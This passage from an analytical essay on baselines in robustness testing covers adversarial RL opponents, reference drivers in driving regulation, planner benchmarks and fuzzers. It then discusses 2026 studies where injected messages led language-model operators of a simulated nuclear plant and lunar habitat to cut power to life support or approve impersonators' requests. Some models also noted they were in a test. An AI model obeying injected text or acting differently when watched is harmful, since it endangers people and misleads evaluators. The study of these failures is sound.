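PA-ATLA scores highest under SA-RL, with more than twice Advis's score, and narrowly highest under PA-AD. Under Robust SARSA, Advis scores almost twice as high as PA-ATLA. PA-ATLA was trained against a PA-AD-type attacker, which may be why it withstands that attack but not Robust SARSA. A paper could report either agent as the more robust, with accurate numbers, by running only one attack. Scores also vary widely between episodes, so the narrow lead under PA-AD is weak evidence of a real difference.

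The thorough search took about 8,292 processor-hours per robot to attack all six agents, nearly a year of work for one processor core. A smaller search may sometimes be enough. Andam and colleagues drew between 7 and 56 settings of Robust SARSA at random and used them against PA-ATLA. As the number of draws grew, the strongest attacks came closer to those of the full search, though none was stronger.

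Even the full search doesn't find the true worst case. Andam and colleagues also used these attackers to choose the defended agents' training settings, so an attacker not used for that choice might do more damage. Their software includes random noise as an attack, but their main results cover only trained attackers, so we can't tell from them how much more damage a trained attacker does than random noise.

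A robustness number is more useful if its publisher also states which attacks produced it, how many settings of each they tried, and whether they repeated the search for every agent. Results under random noise belong in the same table because it is the only attack that is the same for every agent. The gap between those results and the results under the best trained attacker measures how much more damage the search produced.

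### Opponents that move at random or not at all

In a game between two robots, the attacker doesn't need access to the other robot's sensors, because the other robot observes its body. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained attackers of this kind for 20 million steps against robots that had learned by playing each other for at least 680 million. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but fell into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

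The attacker won by finding particular positions that the runner handled badly, not just by doing something unfamiliar, such as lying on the ground. Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange behaviour would confuse the runner by using two scripted opponents, one that moves its joints at random and one that applies no force and collapses. Both were at least as strange as anything the runner met in training, but each won less than 1% of games.

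Recordings of activity in the runner's network support this. The random opponent caused activity almost as unusual as the trained attacker did, but the runner still beat the random opponent nearly every time.

The control results were different in Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out, where the random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games, presumably because the kicker often misses by itself. A trained goalkeeper's win rate in that game has to be compared with these rates, because without them the goalkeeper would get credit for every missed shot.

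The results from the two scripts could not rule out that the trained blocker was simply good at blocking from the ground. To test this, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the opponent with a constant, typical starting position and changed nothing else.

| Blocker's share of wins | Normal runner | Runner that can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |
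| Random or motionless blocker | under 1% | not reported |

The blinded runner wins 99% of games against the attacker, so the attacker had been winning through what the runner saw. Like the oscillators, this runner is immune because it doesn't use the attacked channel. But blinding also makes it lose far more often to a normal blocker, which it needs to see to avoid. The robots in Raffin and colleagues' test did no worse for ignoring the noisy sensor, which shows that the sensor was unimportant.

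The attack had limits. In a sumo match between humanoid robots, where falling over loses the game, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. But against two other victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did. It also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots, whose bodies give an opponent fewer joint positions to manipulate.

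### What followed

The natural defence is to train the runner against its attacker. This reduced the attacker's wins from 87% to about 10%, but the retrained runner lost its ability to play against normal blockers. Training against both kinds of opponent worked better, although the normal blocker's share of wins still rose to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first attacker had. They used a different method, lying flat so that the runner tripped over them. A saved attacker is therefore a good regression test for whether an old weakness has returned, but it doesn't rule out new ones. The same is true of saved attacks on network defenders.

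Gleave and colleagues based their attackers' rewards only on winning or losing. Later researchers designed rewards that also encourage an attacker to lower the victim's score or change its behaviour, but used the same reward for every task. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) adapts the reward to each victim. A language model writes several candidate rewards, an attacker trains briefly with each, and a second language model selects the best and passes its training record back for another round. In sumo, for example, the rewards include a bonus for unbalancing the opponent and a penalty for tilting.

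Jiang and colleagues also use the random policy for a new purpose, to find the moments when a mistake harms the victim most. A learned switch replaces the victim's action with a random one at a limited number of steps, and is trained to make those replacements as damaging as possible. The attacker then receives extra reward for disturbing the victim at such moments.

They report that their attackers succeed more often than those of earlier methods. But a person or a model must now choose the reward for each victim, as well as the learning rates, so two laboratories have even more ways to get different attackers and different scores. The random and motionless opponents are the same in every laboratory and take a few minutes of simulation to run.

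## Automated driving: reference drivers, rule-based planners and random test generation

In automated driving, a scripted policy can affect whether regulators approve a car, while in most disruption tests it only helps readers interpret a score. Researchers also compare learned drivers with scripted ones, and use scripts as a baseline for programs that search for dangerous traffic.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane for long periods without driver input. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* calls it the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. Countries adopted it in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

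An approved system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide which crashes are preventable, the regulation describes two scripted drivers, each meant to represent a competent and careful person. These scripts set a minimum standard. If the scripted driver avoids a crash in simulation, the automated car should avoid it too. If the scripted driver crashes, the crash counts as unpreventable, although automated cars are still expected to avoid some of these crashes.

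### A cut-in worked by hand

A cut-in happens when a slower car moves from the next lane into the space ahead. The regulation's first model responds in three steps:

1. It ignores the other car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. Smaller movements count as ordinary wandering.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
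3. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.59 m/s². It brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is under 2 seconds.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing a steady 24 km/h cuts in, so the gap between them closes at 10 m/s. The gap is 20 m when the slower car passes the 0.375 m mark, and that car is fully in the automated car's path before the two could collide. The scenario is invented, but the braking figures come from the regulation.

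| Phase | Duration | Closing speed at the end | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk and reacting | 1.15 s | 10 m/s | 11.50 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 7.7 m/s | 5.54 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.02 s | 0 | 3.93 m |
| Total | 2.77 s | | 20.97 m |

The model needs 21 m and has 20, so it hits the other car with a closing speed of about 14 km/h. The crash counts as unpreventable. If the gap had been 22 m, the model would have avoided the crash with a metre to spare, and an automated car would have had to do the same. (The regulation allows slightly harder braking, 0.85 g, once the other car is fully in front. That would reduce the 21 m by at most 0.6 m.)

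For any closing speed w and any delay t before braking starts, the gap the model needs is

D = w(t + 0.3) + w² / 15.18 − 0.11

where 15.18 is twice the full braking rate, and the 0.3 and 0.11 account for the gradual build-up. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds w/10 metres.

| Closing speed | Gap needed, delay 0.65 s | Delay 1.15 s (the regulation's) | Delay 1.65 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 6.3 m | 8.8 m | 11.3 m |
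| 36 km/h | 16.0 m | 21.0 m | 26.0 m |
| 54 km/h | 29.0 m | 36.5 m | 44.0 m |

In the second row, changing the delay by half a second reclassifies every cut-in with a gap between 16 and 21 m. The delay can matter more than how hard the driver brakes. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) models another of the regulation's requirements as a driver that brakes at only 6 m/s² but reacts within 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 36 km/h, this driver would need 11.8 m from the moment it recognises the danger.

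The regulation's second model can react before the other car leaves its usual part of the lane. It checks whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, would reach the automated car's path before the automated car has passed. If so, it compares the gap with a safe distance and an unsafe one, and brakes harder the closer the gap is to the unsafe distance. Engineers call this fuzzy logic because the response changes gradually instead of switching on at a threshold. After a delay of 0.75 seconds, the model brakes at up to 4 m/s² when the danger is mild and up to 6 m/s² when a collision is near.

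At the speeds in the example, the formulas produce gentle braking at gaps of up to 48 m. Suppose the gap is 45 m, both cars are 4.5 m long, and their sides are 1.6 m apart. A drift of 0.3 m/s towards the automated car is enough to make the model slow down at about 0.9 m/s², although many drivers would not react to such a drift.

### How the scripted drivers compare with people

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real cut-ins. The recordings come from a study of more than 3,000 American volunteers whose cars were fitted with cameras and radar. In all 38, the driver braked and narrowly avoided a crash. Olleja and colleagues reconstructed each cut-in in a simulator, removed the driver's braking, and let each model respond instead.

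They also ran a do-nothing baseline, in which the car kept its speed and crashed in 24 of the 38 events. The other 14 events can show when a model brakes, but not whether it prevents crashes, because the car didn't crash in them even without braking.

| Driver | Crashes in 38 events | Start of braking compared with the human driver (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | – |
| First model | 3 | 0.5 s later |
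| Second model | 0 | 0.7 s earlier |
| No reaction | 24 | – |

The first model prevented 21 of the 24 crashes, while ordinary drivers prevented all of them. It braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. Its three crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly. The model responds to the other car's position and always takes the same time to react, so a sudden swerve doesn't make it respond faster.

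The second model braked earlier than the human in 28 events, by more than two seconds in five of them. In one event it reacted to a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is neither competent nor careful, and that the second may be too careful.

The human drivers have a perfect record partly because only near-crashes were chosen, though just 3 of the 685 events in the original selection were crashes. The first model failed in 13% of the 24 informative events, but with so few events its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. Olleja and colleagues count the human reaction as starting when deceleration reaches just 0.2 m/s², which easing off the accelerator could produce, so the humans' lead in actual braking may be shorter than half a second. However, two-thirds of these drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were average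 at best, so a careful driver should have reacted sooner.

Both errors matter for approval. If the reference driver is too slow, crashes that people would avoid are classed as unpreventable. In the worked example, if a person braked half a second before the first model, this would happen to every crash at a gap between 16 and 21 m. An overcautious reference driver can cause a crash to be classed as preventable when no person could have avoided it. For example, it may slow down for a harmless drift and so happen to avoid a sudden cut-in two seconds later. The regulation offers both models as guidance without preferring either, so the choice between them can determine whether a particular crash counts against a manufacturer.

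Newer rules are even less specific. UN News (2026) reports that global rules adopted in June 2026 require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposed guide to those rules, would have manufacturers describe how they apply this standard, and gives a reference driver as one possible approach. Two manufacturers could then meet the same requirement with different scripts. Publishing each script's delays and braking limits would let others check how much the results depend on them.

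### A rule-based planner against learned ones

The regulation's scripts only brake, while a planner has to drive the whole route. In planning too, a script set a standard that learned systems struggled to meet.

nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds and starts from a real traffic situation. A planner receives the true positions of everything around it, so the test leaves out errors in perception. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, comfort, speed and distance from danger. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces the scenario's score to zero. The other cars either repeat their recorded movements or react to the planner's car.

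Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared learned planners with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old. IDM follows the centre of its lane and sets its acceleration to

a · [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s\* / s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the desired gap. The limit a and the exponent δ are constants that a person chooses. The car accelerates on an open road, eases off as it nears the target speed, and brakes when the gap becomes too small.

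With reacting traffic, IDM scored 77 and the best of three established learned planners scored 72. Dauner and colleagues then built a stronger script, PDM-Closed, which works as follows:

1. It generates 15 possible paths by running IDM at five target speeds, each at the centre of the lane and one metre to either side.
2. It predicts that everything else on the road will keep its present speed and direction.
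3. It simulates four seconds of each path and scores the results for safety, progress and comfort.
4. It follows the best path, but makes an emergency stop if that path leads to a collision within two seconds.

PDM-Closed scored 92. A version with a learned component that adjusts only the later part of the path won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other entries.

The ranking depended on what the test measured. nuPlan can also score how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path, without letting the planner drive. On this measure PDM-Closed scored 42 and the three learned planners scored between 64 and 83. Reducing IDM's acceleration limit to a tenth of its usual value raised its prediction score from 38 to 48 but lowered its driving score from 77 to 54. Many researchers had trained planners to predict and compared them only with other learned planners, so they could have missed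 that an old rule-based planner drove better.

PDM-Closed also benefited from its designers' knowledge of the test. Its scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's own, and it simulates its paths with the same vehicle model and controller settings as the benchmark. Like the greedy scripts for power grids, it can try its options in a very good copy of the test. Its score shows that this kind of search is enough to do well on nuPlan, but a planner on a real road would have no published scoring function to imitate.

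Planners based on IDM may also benefit from the simulated traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out that a version of IDM drives nuPlan's reacting cars, so these planners share assumptions with the traffic model. IDM leads the best of the three learned planners by 5 points when the traffic reacts and by 3 when it is recorded, so the shared assumptions could explain at most part of its lead.

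### Rarer scenarios and the standing in 2026

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, which edits nuPlan's recordings to create situations that are too rare to collect and too dangerous to stage. Some edits add construction zones, accident sites or pedestrians who step into the road, while others require the vehicle to merge in dense traffic. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compares recent planners on both nuPlan and interPlan.

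| Planner | Type | nuPlan, recorded traffic | nuPlan, reacting traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rules | 75.6 | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | not reported | 93.8 | not reported |
| FlowDrive\* | learned, with extra processing | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
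| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* combined | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |
| Replay of the human driver | recording | 93.5 | 80.3 | 14.8 |

Rule-based planners no longer lead on ordinary scenarios. GIGAFLOW, a closed-source planner trained by reinforcement learning, beats the rule-based PDM-Closed by 1.7 points. FlowDrive trails PDM-Closed by 1.6 points in recorded traffic and by almost 7 when the other cars react using IDM, so testing only with reacting traffic would make PDM-Closed's advantage look about four times as large.

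PDM-Closed loses more than half its score on the edited scenarios, so its score of 92 did not show that it could handle unusual ones. One likely reason is that its paths stay within a metre of the lane's centre, which isn't enough to get around a car that blocks the lane. It still beats FlowDrive and Diffusion Planner, the two recent planners here that rely on learning alone. It is unknown whether GIGAFLOW would do better. Hybrids get the best results, as in the power-grid competitions. Mosaic uses a scoring rule to choose between PDM-Closed's path and FlowDrive\*'s at each step, and scores 10 points more on interPlan than either planner alone.

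These averages can hide serious failures. In Le Large and colleagues' tests, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* each caused 25 collisions, and Mosaic still caused 16.

The last row uses a recording of a human driver as the reference. The human presumably drove safely, but the replay repeats the same movements whatever happens, so it drives into other cars when they behave differently and into obstacles that an edit puts in its way. Its score of 14.8 on interPlan therefore does not estimate how a person would do there, and normalising scores with this replay as the ceiling would make nearly every planner look superhuman.

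If test designers keep making scenarios harder, eventually no driver could avoid the crash. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) therefore limits its newer set, InterPlan-LongTail, to rare situations that are dangerous but still recoverable. The same problem arises when programs generate dangerous traffic automatically.

### Learned test generators against random ones

SafeBench, a 2022 driving benchmark, uses four algorithms to find harmful versions of eight types of dangerous situation, such as an unprotected turn or a car that runs a red light. Some of the algorithms look for starting positions that lead to a collision, while others adjust the path of another road user. In its tests, agents that did better in ordinary traffic tended to do worse in the dangerous scenarios.

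Such a generator needs its own baseline, because random changes to traffic also cause crashes. Learning has helped only if the learned generator finds more failures than a random one.

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) introduced MORLOT, a test generator that beat a random generator in its original evaluation. At each step, it picks one of 17 small changes, such as slightly speeding up the car ahead, moving a pedestrian or thickening the fog. The changes are meant to make an automated car break any of six requirements, including keeping to its lane and avoiding collisions.

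In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in the CARLA driving simulator. They found an initially undocumented setting in MORLOT's software that changes how the program detects collisions. With one value of this setting, the random generator's collisions count only if the measured distance between two objects reaches zero. But the simulator's collision sensors often register an impact when that distance is still slightly above zero. MORLOT's code corrects for this by setting the distance to zero whenever a sensor reports a collision. The random generator had no such correction, so many of its collisions didn't count.

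The table gives the average number of violations found in four hours, over 20 runs.

| Generator | Straight road | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |
| Random, distances only | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |
| Random, with collision sensors | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |

With distances only, MORLOT finds three to five times as many violations as the random generator, which matches the original result, but the two are statistically indistinguishable when the sensors are on. An undocumented software detail also put one side of a comparison at a disadvantage in CAGE Challenge 4, where orders were discarded.

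MORLOT learned very little. It stores what it learns in a table with one row per situation, but it defines each situation by the exact values of 19 variables, so it almost never encounters the same one twice. It also spent much of its time trying to cause collisions with fixed objects, which never happened in any run.

Giamattei and colleagues then trained a better generator. It uses a neural network (DQN), which can treat similar situations alike, and they trained it only to make the automated car hit the car ahead. It caused about twice as many collisions as random choices on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn. Its reward increased as the two cars got closer, and on the left turn it learned to stay close without colliding. The random generator's car mostly drove straight into an obstacle at the start of that bend, where the automated car ran into it.

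In most of the collisions on all three roads, the car ahead typically hit something at the roadside and came to rest partly in the lane, and the automated car failed to avoid it. Someone who had watched a few of these recordings could write a script that stops the lead car partly in the lane. That script would be a harder baseline to beat than random choices, much as Wrecker was for the trained attackers in network defence.

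### Five fuzzers and a random baseline

Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a program generates many unusual inputs and records which ones cause failures. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing. Each had 12 hours to find starting conditions that made a learned agent fail. The agents drove a small car up a hill, walked on two legs, or drove through a city in the CARLA simulator. In CARLA, a failure (which the paper calls a crash) could be a collision or not reaching the destination in time.

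On the hill task, random testing found 5,731 crashes, almost as many as the 5,861 found by the best fuzzer. The table gives averages over five runs for the other two tasks.

| Generator | Walking: tests run | Walking: crashes | Crashes per 100 tests | CARLA: tests run | CARLA: crashes | Crashes per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 2,377 | 157 | 6.6 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 1,909 | 291 | 15.2 |
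| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 2,175 | 195 | 9.0 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 | 2,380 | 188 | 7.9 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2,217 | 140 | 6.3 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 | 2,067 | 77 | 3.8 |

Random testing came second on the walking task, ahead of four fuzzers. Part of the reason is speed, since a program that spends no time choosing its tests can run more of them. QDFuzz's tests were three times as likely to cause a crash as random ones, but it ran fewer than a third as many. If the researchers had allowed each method the same number of tests instead of the same number of hours, QDFuzz would probably have come first. But speed doesn't explain everything. G-Model, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz found fewer crashes per test than random choices did, so on this task their guidance was worse than none. (CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every run, which is also the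 number of starting inputs, so it may stop after one crash for each.)

In CARLA, simulation takes most of the time and all the methods ran about 2,000 tests, so good guidance should matter more there. Kang and colleagues conclude that it does, but their evidence is mixed. QDFuzz leads random testing by 38 crashes, but its results varied so much between runs that the standard error of its average is about 60. MDPFuzz leads by 134 with a standard error of about 72, which is suggestive but not conclusive for this task alone. G-Model's lead of 31 is smaller but more reliable, because its runs were much more consistent.

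A generator can also score well on crash counts by finding the same weakness repeatedly. Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes by how the agent moved. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they fell into only 2 groups on average, compared with 6.2 for random testing and 10.4 for G-Model. Variety has practical value, since the fuzzers designed to find varied crashes brought the largest improvements when Kang and colleagues retrained the agents on what each method had found.

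To avoid counting impossible tests, Kang and colleagues accepted a crash only if a second, independently trained agent completed the same test. This agent serves the same purpose as the scripted driver in Regulation 157, which is to determine which crashes were preventable. The check is cautious in that it excludes crashes neither agent avoided, even if a better driver could have avoided them. A written rule can also serve as the reference, and *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) already includes the regulation's second model in its generator of adversarial traffic. The choice of reference then affects the count, just as it affects approval. A generator that relied on the first model would discard some crashes that ordinary drivers would have avoided.

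Random testing can also estimate how often the agent fails, which the fuzzers can't do. When a program draws its tests at random from a stated range, the share that end in a crash estimates the failure rate over that range, about 7% for the agent in CARLA. MDPFuzz's 15% doesn't estimate this rate, because the program deliberately returns to places where it has found crashes before. The random figure applies only to the range tested, so to estimate how often the agent would crash on real roads, testers would have to draw scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in real traffic.

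## Language-model operators under pre-written attacks

A language-model operator reads messages as well as instruments, so an attacker can try to persuade it to do harm. Two 2026 studies tested such operators in simulations, one of a nuclear power station and the other of a habitat on the Moon. Both used a scripted attacker, with attack texts written in advance. Neither study reports a score for a scripted operator, which makes the language models' scores hard to interpret.

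### Five operators in a control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) puts a team of five operators in charge of a simulated nuclear plant. The same language model plays all five roles: a senior operator with final command, a reactor-side operator, a turbine-side operator, a field operator limited to minor jobs, and a safety adviser who reviews decisions.

At every step the simulator checks six critical safety functions: control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the core, disposal of that heat, soundness of the coolant circuit, soundness of the containment building, and control of radioactivity. If the plant loses any of them, the attack succeeds and the run ends immediately. The simulator's state shows whether harm occurred, so no language model has to judge whether a reply was dangerous.

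Parts of the defence are hand-written. A fixed table assigns each requested action a level of authority. The simulator always refuses some actions, such as bypassing a safety system, and passes other high-impact ones to a short script that stands in for a human approver.

The attacker can only send messages, which appear to come from an outside body, internal staff, a supplier, or an auxiliary program that the operators consult. To build the attacks, Lee and colleagues had a language model write up to ten messages per session, showing it a summary of what each message had triggered before it wrote the next. They recorded the messages and later replayed 149 of the sessions, word for word, to teams built from four different models.

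| Model | Sessions in which the plant lost a function | Share of 149 | Of these, sessions that defeated no other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 |

The best and worst models differ by only five sessions. Their 95% intervals overlap, running from about 5% to 14% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from about 8% to 18% for Gemma, so the table doesn't support a ranking.

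The last column shows that fifty sessions defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. If each model failed at its own rate, independently of the others, we would expect similar numbers, with about 55 sessions defeating at least one model and 0.02 defeating all four. Lee and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these results that the models have almost entirely different weaknesses. They suggest that a panel of all four, in which any member can veto an action, might stop all of these attacks.

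Each model faced each session only once, so a second run of the same model would help. If GPT-5.4-mini failed on a mostly different set of sessions the next time, the small overlap between the models' failures would be largely luck. Such variation is possible, since two identical copies of the network defender KEEP got different scores on the same scenarios. The breakdown by type of attack also rests on few cases. GPT-5.4-mini looks weak against messages that impersonate an authority and Qwen looks strong, but the counts are 7 and 2 out of 31.

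### What replay controls for

A language model that writes attacks may, by chance, write stronger ones against one team than another. Fixed replay removes this variation because every team receives the same messages in the same order, and it allows a paired comparison.

Replaying recorded messages also removes the attacker's ability to respond. Each message was a response to something a different team had done, so the attacker carries on with the plan even if the new team has already refused or has agreed to something else.

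Lee and colleagues also tested two of the models with fresh attacks, in 574 sessions each. The plant lost a function in 23.7% of GPT-5.4-mini's sessions and 37.5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Both rates are far higher than under replay, where GPT-5.4-mini's plant lost a function in only four more sessions than Claude Haiku 4.5's. The fresh attacks are better evidence of which model is more vulnerable to an attacker that adapts, because the intervals for their two rates don't overlap.

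The lost ability to respond is probably not the only reason for the lower rates. Only sessions with at least three messages were eligible for replay. Because a session ends when the plant loses a function, this rule excluded every attack that had originally succeeded on its first or second message. Lee and colleagues report that almost all successes came within the first three messages, so the selection may have removed many of the most effective attacks.

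They warn that the replay is not a worst-case test and doesn't estimate how badly each model would do against an attacker that tailors its messages. The trained attackers in CAGE Challenge 4 show how much difference tailoring can make. They also warn that the attacker wrote some sessions against a particular "seed defender", so the collection may over-represent attacks on that defender's weaknesses. A model that shares those weaknesses would look worse than it should compared with the others.

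### One defence, two models

The simulator has ten optional guardrails, including a check on the sender's signature, a rule that two operators must agree to major actions, and a limit on how many messages one sender may submit. Lee and colleagues tested the two models with no guardrails and with all ten, with and without the safety adviser, starting either from normal operation or with a small coolant leak. The table gives attack success rates under fresh attacks, each based on about 72 sessions.

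| Start and adviser | GPT-5.4-mini, no guardrails | GPT-5.4-mini, all ten | Claude Haiku 4.5, no guardrails | Claude Haiku 4.5, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, adviser | 18.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Normal, no adviser | 26.4% | 20.8% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Leak, adviser | 40.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Leak, no adviser | 23.6% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% |

Averaged over the four rows, the guardrails lower GPT-5.4-mini's rate by 6.9 points and raise Claude Haiku 4.5's by 2.1. Lee and colleagues conclude that the same defence can help one model and harm another. The evidence for harm is weaker, because with this many sessions the standard error is about 4 points for the 2.1-point rise and about 8 for the 9.8-point rise in the top row. There is better evidence that the guardrails did much less for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for GPT-5.4-mini in the top row, but that row shows the largest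 contrast of the four, and Lee and colleagues want it repeated with more seeds. The replayed sessions can't confirm this difference because none of them used the top row's settings with guardrails on.

The adviser's effect is even less consistent. With guardrails on and a normal start, adding the adviser cuts GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 20.8% to 1.4% but raises Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from impersonators that the GPT adviser rejected, which may explain the difference. With a leak and no guardrails, however, the adviser raises GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 23.6% to 40.3%. Averaged over all settings, it lowers both models' rates by about 3 points.

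A simple scripted operator would help separate the effect of the guardrails from that of the model. Testers could write down the action that each recorded session is meant to obtain and have a script request exactly that action. Running this fully obedient operator without guardrails would show how many of the 149 sessions can do any damage, and running it with guardrails would show how many the guardrails stop by themselves.

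### Life support on the Moon

In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) gave language models control of the life-support equipment in a simulated lunar habitat. Habdank instructed each model to keep four crew members alive. Every four simulated hours, for up to 24 shifts, the model read a report and could change the equipment's settings. From the seventh shift on, an attacker's text followed the truthful readings in the report. The attacker couldn't falsify sensor readings or operate any equipment.

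The texts are fixed and arrive in the same order whatever the model does. The same text can reach the model through a channel that its instructions describe as a trusted source of assignments, as messages from a peer, or as unverified material. Habdank counts a shutdown when the model cuts the power to one of two carbon-dioxide removers or to the oxygen generator. The study ran 893 episodes and kept 720 after technical checks.

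| Model | Shutdowns, trusted channel | Still off at the end | Whole crew dead | Shutdowns, peer channel | Shutdowns, unverified channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 15 | 15 | 14 | 11 of 41 | 0 of 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 32 of 33 | 16 | 7 | 12 of 45 | 4 of 17 |
| GPT-6 | 1 of 33 | 0 | 0 | not run | not run |

Claude Haiku 4.5 shut something down in 5 of 10 attacked episodes, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 13. The rows combine several attack texts and two versions of the instructions, so small differences between models mean little. The effect of the channel is much clearer. Grok 4.7 obeyed a text every time it came through the trusted channel but never when the identical text came from a peer.

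The improvement from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 is also large, but the same reservation applies as for the seed defender in NRT-Bench. Habdank chose attacks that had worked against earlier models and did not adjust them for the new ones. GPT-6 may resist this kind of attack in general, or only the texts that defeated its predecessor.

A scripted controller does the same thing in a test as in a real habitat, but a language model may detect that it is in a test and act differently. Grok 4.7's recorded reasoning referred to a simulation before any attack arrived in 54 of 72 episodes, and Grok 4.6's did so in 11 of 140. This did not make Grok 4.7 safer on the trusted channel, where all six episodes ended with life support off, including the five that contained such a reference.

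### The missing operators

Habdank ran 38 full-length episodes without an attack. No model shut down life support in any of them, though one crew member died in one episode. The simulator's model of crew health is partly random, and 19 of the 590 full-length episodes without a shutdown included at least one death. If Habdank had counted deaths as successful attacks, about 3% of these 590 episodes would have been recorded as failures by the models.

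A control attack used the same style of text to ask for a redundant check to be skipped, which was harmless. On the trusted channel, GPT-5.6 left life support off at the end of at least one shift in 13 of 17 episodes but skipped the check in only 5 of 17. Habdank treats this as a hypothesis for later work, because the two sets of texts differ in more than their consequences and the study made about a hundred such comparisons.

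Lee and colleagues report no undisturbed runs. Their simulator logs unsafe actions that occur without an attacker, but the paper doesn't say how common they are. This omission matters most for the coolant leak, where GPT-5.4-mini's attack success rate averages 31%, compared with 17% from a normal start. The leak may make the team easier to deceive, or the team may lose some plants by mishandling the leak regardless of the messages. Running the same starts without messages would distinguish these explanations.

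Neither study includes a do-nothing operator. In normal operation, the simulated nuclear plant stays within its usual limits until somebody changes something, so a do-nothing operator would have an attack success rate of zero in the 55 replayed sessions that start this way. Gemma's team lost 6 of those sessions and Qwen's lost 8. The outcome of the leak sessions is harder to predict, because the team is supposed to authorise an emergency supply of cooling water and an idle operator might lose the plant. In that case the leak sessions would reward competent work, but otherwise the do-nothing operator would have a perfect score on the whole benchmark.

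The lunar habitat's equipment keeps the crew alive by default, so an operator that never touched the controls would never shut down life support and would tie with Claude Sonnet 5 for first place. Habdank's program already starts each episode with 24 hours in which nobody operates the habitat, so a full-length run without an operator would take almost no extra work. It would also show how many of the random deaths occur without anybody's involvement. Habdank used unstable habitats in pilot work but left them out of the reported episodes. Including them would add episodes in which an idle operator could do badly.

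Both studies also lack a conventional automatic controller. For the habitat, this could be a few lines of code that increase carbon-dioxide removal when the level rises, and for the nuclear plant, a rule that starts the emergency water supply when coolant pressure falls too low. These attacks can't affect such a controller because it reads instruments but not messages. Its score would still be a useful baseline, like that of the walking robot that uses no sensors. If the controller handles the leak and the messages contain nothing the operators need, the language models add risk without benefit on this test.

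To show a benefit, testers would have to mix in genuine messages that matter, such as a maintenance notice that requires the team to take a pump out of service. An operator that ignored every message would then fail part of the job.

### Inaction as a perfect safety score

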